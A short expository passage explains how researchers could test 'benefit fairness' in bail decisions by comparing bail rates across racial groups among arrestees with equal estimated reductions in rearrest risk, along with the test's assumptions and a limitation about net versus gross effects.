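Researchers could use the same data to test benefit fairness. They could estimate how much bail reduces the chance of rearrest for each kind of arrestee, then compare the bail rates of white and non-white people with the same estimated reduction. They would need to assume unconfoundedness but not monotonicity. The test would still treat bail that prevents 5 offences per 100 people and causes none as equivalent to bail that prevents 15 and causes 10.
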